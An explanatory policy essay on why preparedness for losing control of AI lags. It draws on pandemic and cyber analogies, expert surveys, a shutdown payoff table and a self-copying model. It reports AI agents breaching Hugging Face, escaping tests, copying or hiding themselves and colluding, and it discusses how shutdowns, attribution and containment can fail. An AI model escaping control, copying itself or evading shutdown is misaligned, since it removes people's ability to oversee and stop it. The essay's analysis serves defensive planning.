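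Cybersecurity has a similar history. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the Defense Department funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the East Coast, and Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents the next year.

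AI had no comparable event before July 2026. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for officials to deal with them all in advance.

Governments have sometimes prepared for a threat before it caused a disaster. The CDC began training outbreak investigators in 1951, partly because officials feared biological weapons during the Korean War. The United States created its national drug stockpile in 1999, two years before the anthrax letters. Since the 1970s it has also kept a team that can search for a terrorist's nuclear bomb, although no terrorist has set one off. In each case, officials could picture the attack they feared, and it was some department's job to prepare for it.

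Inexperience therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap in preparedness before July 2026. It explains less now, since the October response guidelines and the Super Intelligence Force followed the Hugging Face breach within about three months. But the breach killed nobody and may not lead to the kind of lasting funding that followed the anthrax letters.

Companies will probably gain more experience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in unforeseen ways. Jackson expects many AI accidents that are damaging but far short of catastrophic. Companies would learn from these how to restore a deleted database, but not necessarily how to find a model that is hiding copies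 of itself.

### A risk that sounded speculative

Officials are unlikely to fund a response to something they regard as science fiction. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI. The Institute for Security and Technology later ran two tabletop exercises and found that policymakers poorly understood the possible consequences of losing control of AI. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the institute wrote that there was still no hard evidence that AI could escape control, although there was evidence of people misusing it.

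Many specialists were already worried about AI risks in late 2025, when *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from several countries. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continued.

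Those numbers are hard to take at face value. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of those catastrophes would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The risks surely overlap, so the combined danger is smaller than this suggests. Even so, the survey is better evidence that experts were worried than of how likely a catastrophe is. Many of the 24 risks also do not involve a rogue AI.

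Governments can prepare for a threat without knowing its precise probability. They keep smallpox vaccine, for example, although nobody has caught the disease since 1978. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. Some lawmakers had begun to agree by September 2025, when a bipartisan bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, listed loss of control among the incidents that the Energy Department might have to evaluate.

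The events of 2026 made the subject much harder to dismiss. In September, the UK Parliament letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked the minister for AI what the Hugging Face breach meant for the country's AI safety framework. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios, describes AI companies' exercises for worse incidents, in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, telecommunications, power or water. The planners also discuss how to educate Congress after a major incident.

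An agent that escapes from a test is now a documented danger, so officials have no good reason to leave it out of their plans. But models have copied themselves to other machines only in experiments, so it is still reasonable to argue that the evidence is too uncertain to justify expensive preparations for the most extreme cases.

### No agreed definition or measure

A threshold has to be set on something measurable. Epidemiologists estimate how many others each patient infects and what share of patients die. Security staff score software flaws from 0 to 10. But Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards might interact with them, or which warning signs are best. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues plotted the severity and persistence of their scenarios on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100.

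The WHO published an influenza pandemic plan in 1999, although its member states did not adopt a legal definition of a "pandemic emergency" until 2024. AI companies can likewise act on simple facts, such as a model escaping its sandbox, before settling what "loss of control" means.

Disagreement also matters less in extreme cases. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be considerably easier to detect and verify than milder ones. That is plausible, but by the time everyone recognises an incident, it may already be too large to contain.

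The lack of a definition is therefore a weak reason for having no plan. It better explains why there is no national threshold, because a government can't apply one rule to all companies until they measure incidents in the same way.

### No human culprit and no obvious agency

Much of a government's security system is designed for human opponents. Police look for a suspect, diplomats put pressure on a foreign state, and armed forces threaten to retaliate. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had trouble applying this approach to a rogue AI. They wanted to know what motivated it and how to communicate with it, and they suggested writing rules of engagement for an opponent unlike any the United States had faced.

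The absence of a culprit can't be the main obstacle, however, because natural epidemics don't have one either. Health agencies respond to them well enough to show that a government can prepare for a danger that nobody intended. The harder problem is that a loss of control could require several agencies at once. Colgan and colleagues describe four situations in which the usual ways of stopping a system might fail:

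- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to stop the system.
- The system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost.

A court could compel an unwilling company to act, but a court order wouldn't help a company that can't comply. A company with compromised computers needs technical help, and someone must have the authority to settle disagreements. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

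Governments can create a responsible body fairly quickly if they want one. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* reports that the UK modelled its new AI Taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic. The AI Taskforce reports directly to the prime minister and is now responsible for the government's AI safety institute. But while the Vaccines Taskforce had the fairly clear goal of obtaining vaccines, the AI Taskforce handles both safety and industrial policy, which could conflict if it had to decide whether to stop a successful British company's model.

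The poor fit with existing agencies is a moderately strong explanation for the lag in preparedness. It could waste the first hours of an emergency, but a president or prime minister could largely fix the problem by naming a lead agency and rehearsing with it.

### Expertise and access inside a few companies

A public health laboratory can often study a virus from a patient sample, but an official who wants to study a closed AI model needs the developer's permission and probably help from its staff. Somani and colleagues note that detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. There are also few specialists to hire. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,100, and most of them presumably work on prevention rather than emergency response.

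Governments can prepare for a risk even when the expertise is in private companies. Drug companies make most vaccines, and private security firms investigate many cyberattacks. Governments draw on these companies' knowledge through contracts, information-sharing centres and security clearances.

A security firm usually investigates somebody else's failure, whereas an AI developer that finds its own model misbehaving may have to delay a product, pay damages or explain itself to regulators. Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that the industry is allowed "to grade its own homework". Yet he wants the companies to lead the response by financing a research platform independent of their commercial interests, because he expects Washington to remain deadlocked for years. Such a platform would increase the number of experts, but it would still need access to each company's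 records during an emergency.

One important reason preparedness lags is that developers hold the evidence, which makes other problems worse. Outsiders have less reason to believe the danger is real, less data for setting thresholds and fewer opportunities to test tools. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help with all three.

### Who pays for a shutdown

A company that stops a model loses income immediately and may lose customers to rivals. Most of the benefit goes to people the model would otherwise have harmed, who may not be the company's customers. Experts in the survey summarised by MIT ranked competitive dynamics among the five AI risks with the most severe expected harms.

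A hypothetical example shows how this can discourage preparation. Two AI companies are each considering a commitment to test their shutdown systems regularly and to stop their leading model whenever staff can't rule out that a serious alert is real.

- The commitment costs a company $80 million a year in staff and interrupted work.
- It reduces the expected harm from that company's models by $1 billion a year. Of this saving, $50 million goes to the company itself, $50 million to its rival (because a disaster would damage trust in the whole industry) and $900 million to the public.
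- If only one company makes the commitment, it loses $60 million of business to the other.

The table gives each company's annual gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which neither makes the commitment.

| | Company B commits | Company B does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| Company A commits | A: +20, B: +20 | A: −90, B: +110 |
| Company A does not commit | A: +110, B: −90 | A: 0, B: 0 |

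A company that commits alone gains $50 million but loses $80 million and another $60 million, for a net loss of $90 million. Its rival gains $50 million from the greater safety and $60 million in new business. Each company does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so neither commits. Yet if both did, each would gain $20 million and the public would gain $1.8 billion.

A law that bound both companies would solve this problem, since neither would lose customers to the other. Sufficient liability would also solve it. The commitment costs a company $140 million if business moves to its rival, so it would pay for itself if the company bore more than 14% of the expected harm from its own models, instead of 5%. The $60 million loss is likely to be larger in a close race, where a short delay can change who is ahead.

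Jackson's argument is a reason to doubt the assumption that caution loses customers. He compares AI competition to a marathon, in which a company or country that limits its losses from accidents could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. If $60 million of business moved to the company that made the commitment, committing alone would be worth $30 million (50 − 80 + 60), and both companies would want to do it.

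That could happen if customers cared enough about reliability, but they may not yet. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Customers also have less reason to reward a company for preventing harm to strangers. They may even dislike a supplier that is quick to stop its models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing a model could disrupt businesses "overnight". Smaller firms are especially exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models.

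The pauses of 2026 show that incentives don't fully determine what companies do, although OpenAI and Anthropic kept their main public products running. Tom's Hardware reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have agreed that a slowdown is needed. This fits the example if each would rather slow down with the others than alone.

Lost revenue and competition are probably the most lasting reasons that preparedness for unsafe AI is behind. They matter most when a company has to withdraw a popular model, and much less when it has to stop one test.

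### What experts expected of the law in 2025

Laws could change these incentives, but a panel of experts doubted that they would. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure in January and February 2025. The study used the Delphi method, so the experts answered the same questions over three rounds and could revise their views after seeing how the group responded.

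The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more sceptical that most were feasible. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks the most promising, and mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

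These results are discouraging because the measures the experts liked least include those that would most change the payoffs in the example. Under a voluntary standard, a cautious company can still lose business to a careless one. Disclosure is more helpful than it may seem, since it could give customers and courts the evidence they need to hold companies responsible. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for faults.

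The study had only 24 participants, so one person changing their answer would move a result by about four percentage points. All of them were based in the United States, and they answered more than a year before the Hugging Face breach. The study covered cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as loss of control, and it asked about making a catastrophe less likely, not about responding to one.

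The panel's forecast about federal law has held up so far. But the panel could not consider the incidents or elections of 2026, so its scepticism is weak evidence about what Congress will do in 2027.

### Few tools to deploy

An emergency plan is of limited use if responders lack the tools to carry it out. In 2001 doctors already had effective antibiotics for anthrax, but Somani and colleagues conclude that containing a loss of control over AI requires advances in technical AI safety. Even cutting the power may not stop an AI system quickly. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing grid power.

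The tools for controlling unsafe AI are immature, which should change how people plan for it but not stop them from planning. Health officials can isolate patients and trace their contacts before a vaccine exists, and companies can likewise install simple circuit-breakers before better tools exist. Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Engineers can add physical controls to these without understanding how the AI reasons.

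Such controls would be blunt, so Gruetzemacher also recommends making society better able to survive their use. Reserves of food and medicine, and backup power for essential services, would make a large shutdown less deadly. Officials might then be more willing to order one in time.

A shortage of tools convincingly explains poor preparedness for a model that has copied itself to unknown machines, because nobody has a reliable way to find every copy. It is a much less convincing explanation when the model is running on its developer's computers. The design of OpenAI's Control Room, for example, does not seem to have required a scientific breakthrough, so the company could probably have built it before its automatic stop failed in September.

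### The case for relying on existing defences

The gap in preparedness may matter less than it seems. An AI has no body, so to cause serious harm it would have to break into computers, pay or deceive people, or help someone make a pathogen. Smith and colleagues point out that a rogue AI agent would act through computer systems, at least at first. Software patches and vaccines work whether a human or an AI is behind the attack. On this view, governments should spend any additional money on securing hospital computers and screening DNA orders rather than on a separate system for rogue AI.

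The incidents of 2026 support this argument. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were, and the UK's AI Security Institute quickly contained an incident of its own. Existing agencies can also adapt. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on AI agents, described in Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. The guidance recommends giving agents access only to what they need, and says emergency controls may have to cut the connection between an agent and the computers running its model.

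Better general defences would be useful even if no AI ever went rogue, because criminals and hostile states exploit the same weaknesses. A new AI agency would compete with CISA for scarce staff and might add to the confusion about who is in charge. If a rogue AI behaved just like a human hacker or a natural disease, these would be nearly decisive reasons not to prepare for it separately.

### Attribution

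Defenders can protect a victim without knowing who is responsible. The FBI took nearly seven years to name the army scientist it blamed for the anthrax letters, but doctors could treat patients straight away. RAND's participants also wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, whoever was behind the attack.

But attribution matters more for stopping the attack at its source. If the agents are running on a developer's machines, identifying the developer also identifies who can switch them off. Hugging Face could revoke access to its own systems, but it could not stop the same agents from attacking another company.

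Existing methods of attributing cyberattacks may give the wrong answer when an AI agent is responsible. Investigators often compare the attacker's code, servers and working habits with those of known groups, but an AI agent can write new code, use strangers' accounts and work at any hour. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that even short-lived autonomy could speed up cyberattacks and create new problems of control, escalation and attribution. RAND's participants also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, because a government that mistook a runaway test for an act of war might retaliate against a country that had not attacked it.

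Existing defences can attribute an attack well enough to start protecting victims, but not well enough to end it. To end it, investigators would also need each developer to keep records that could link an agent to its model and to provide an emergency contact.

### Deterrence

Governments try to deter human attackers by threatening them with prison, sanctions or retaliation, none of which has an obvious equivalent for an AI. Nobody knows whether a rogue system would care about being deleted, and other copies might survive anyway. Some agents in the July breach sacrificed their own chances of success to help others, so threatening to end one agent's run might have had little effect.

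The threat of punishment already does little to deter many cybercriminals, because they live in countries that won't arrest them. Defenders rely more on making attacks difficult, which works even if attackers don't fear punishment. Gruetzemacher thinks this approach might even deter an AI. If society were resilient and its containment plans credible, a system considering a takeover would be less certain of succeeding. This argument assumes an AI that plans far ahead and weighs its chances. It wouldn't apply to an agent that just keeps trying to finish a task.

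Governments can still deter the people who build and run AI systems. A developer that expects to pay heavy damages if its system escapes has a reason to prevent an escape, as in the payoff example. Existing threats of military force would also remain useful during an AI emergency because other states might exploit the confusion, as RAND's participants feared. Existing defences are therefore still worth having, but without an attacker they can deter, governments have to rely more on laws that apply to developers.

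### An adversary that can be copied

The older fields of biosecurity and cybersecurity both have methods for dealing with things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. An outbreak shrinks if *R* is below 1. If everyone is equally exposed and protection works perfectly, this requires protecting more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population, where *R* is the value before protection.

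The same formula can illustrate the spread of a self-copying AI. Suppose each copy creates 1.5 more before someone removes it. Protecting a third of the vulnerable servers would lower *R* to 1, and protecting half would lower it to 0.75. With half protected, 100 copies would lead to about 300 more before the spread died out. Ordinary patching could stop the outbreak even if no defender knew an AI was responsible.

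That calculation is the best argument for relying on existing defences, but it holds only if the AI's methods stay the same. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers, and a researcher greatly slowed it by registering a web address that its code checked before spreading. The worm could not rewrite itself to skip the check, but an AI agent might. If the agent found a new way into servers and *R* rose to 4, defenders would have to protect three-quarters of them. Biological viruses also change, but a new variant usually takes weeks or months to spread widely, while an agent can try a different method within minutes.

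A worm's code is usually recognisable as malicious, but a rogue copy of a model can look just like a legitimate one. The usual cyber defences would detect the copy only when it attacked something, and cleaning up the victim's network would leave it running.

Someone would therefore have to search for copies of the model before the copies attacked, using both the developer's knowledge of the model and cloud companies' records of who is renting suitable chips. Existing cyber agencies could run that search, so a separate AI agency may be unnecessary. But these agencies would need people who understand AI models, agreements with developers and cloud companies, and a plan for this kind of adversary.
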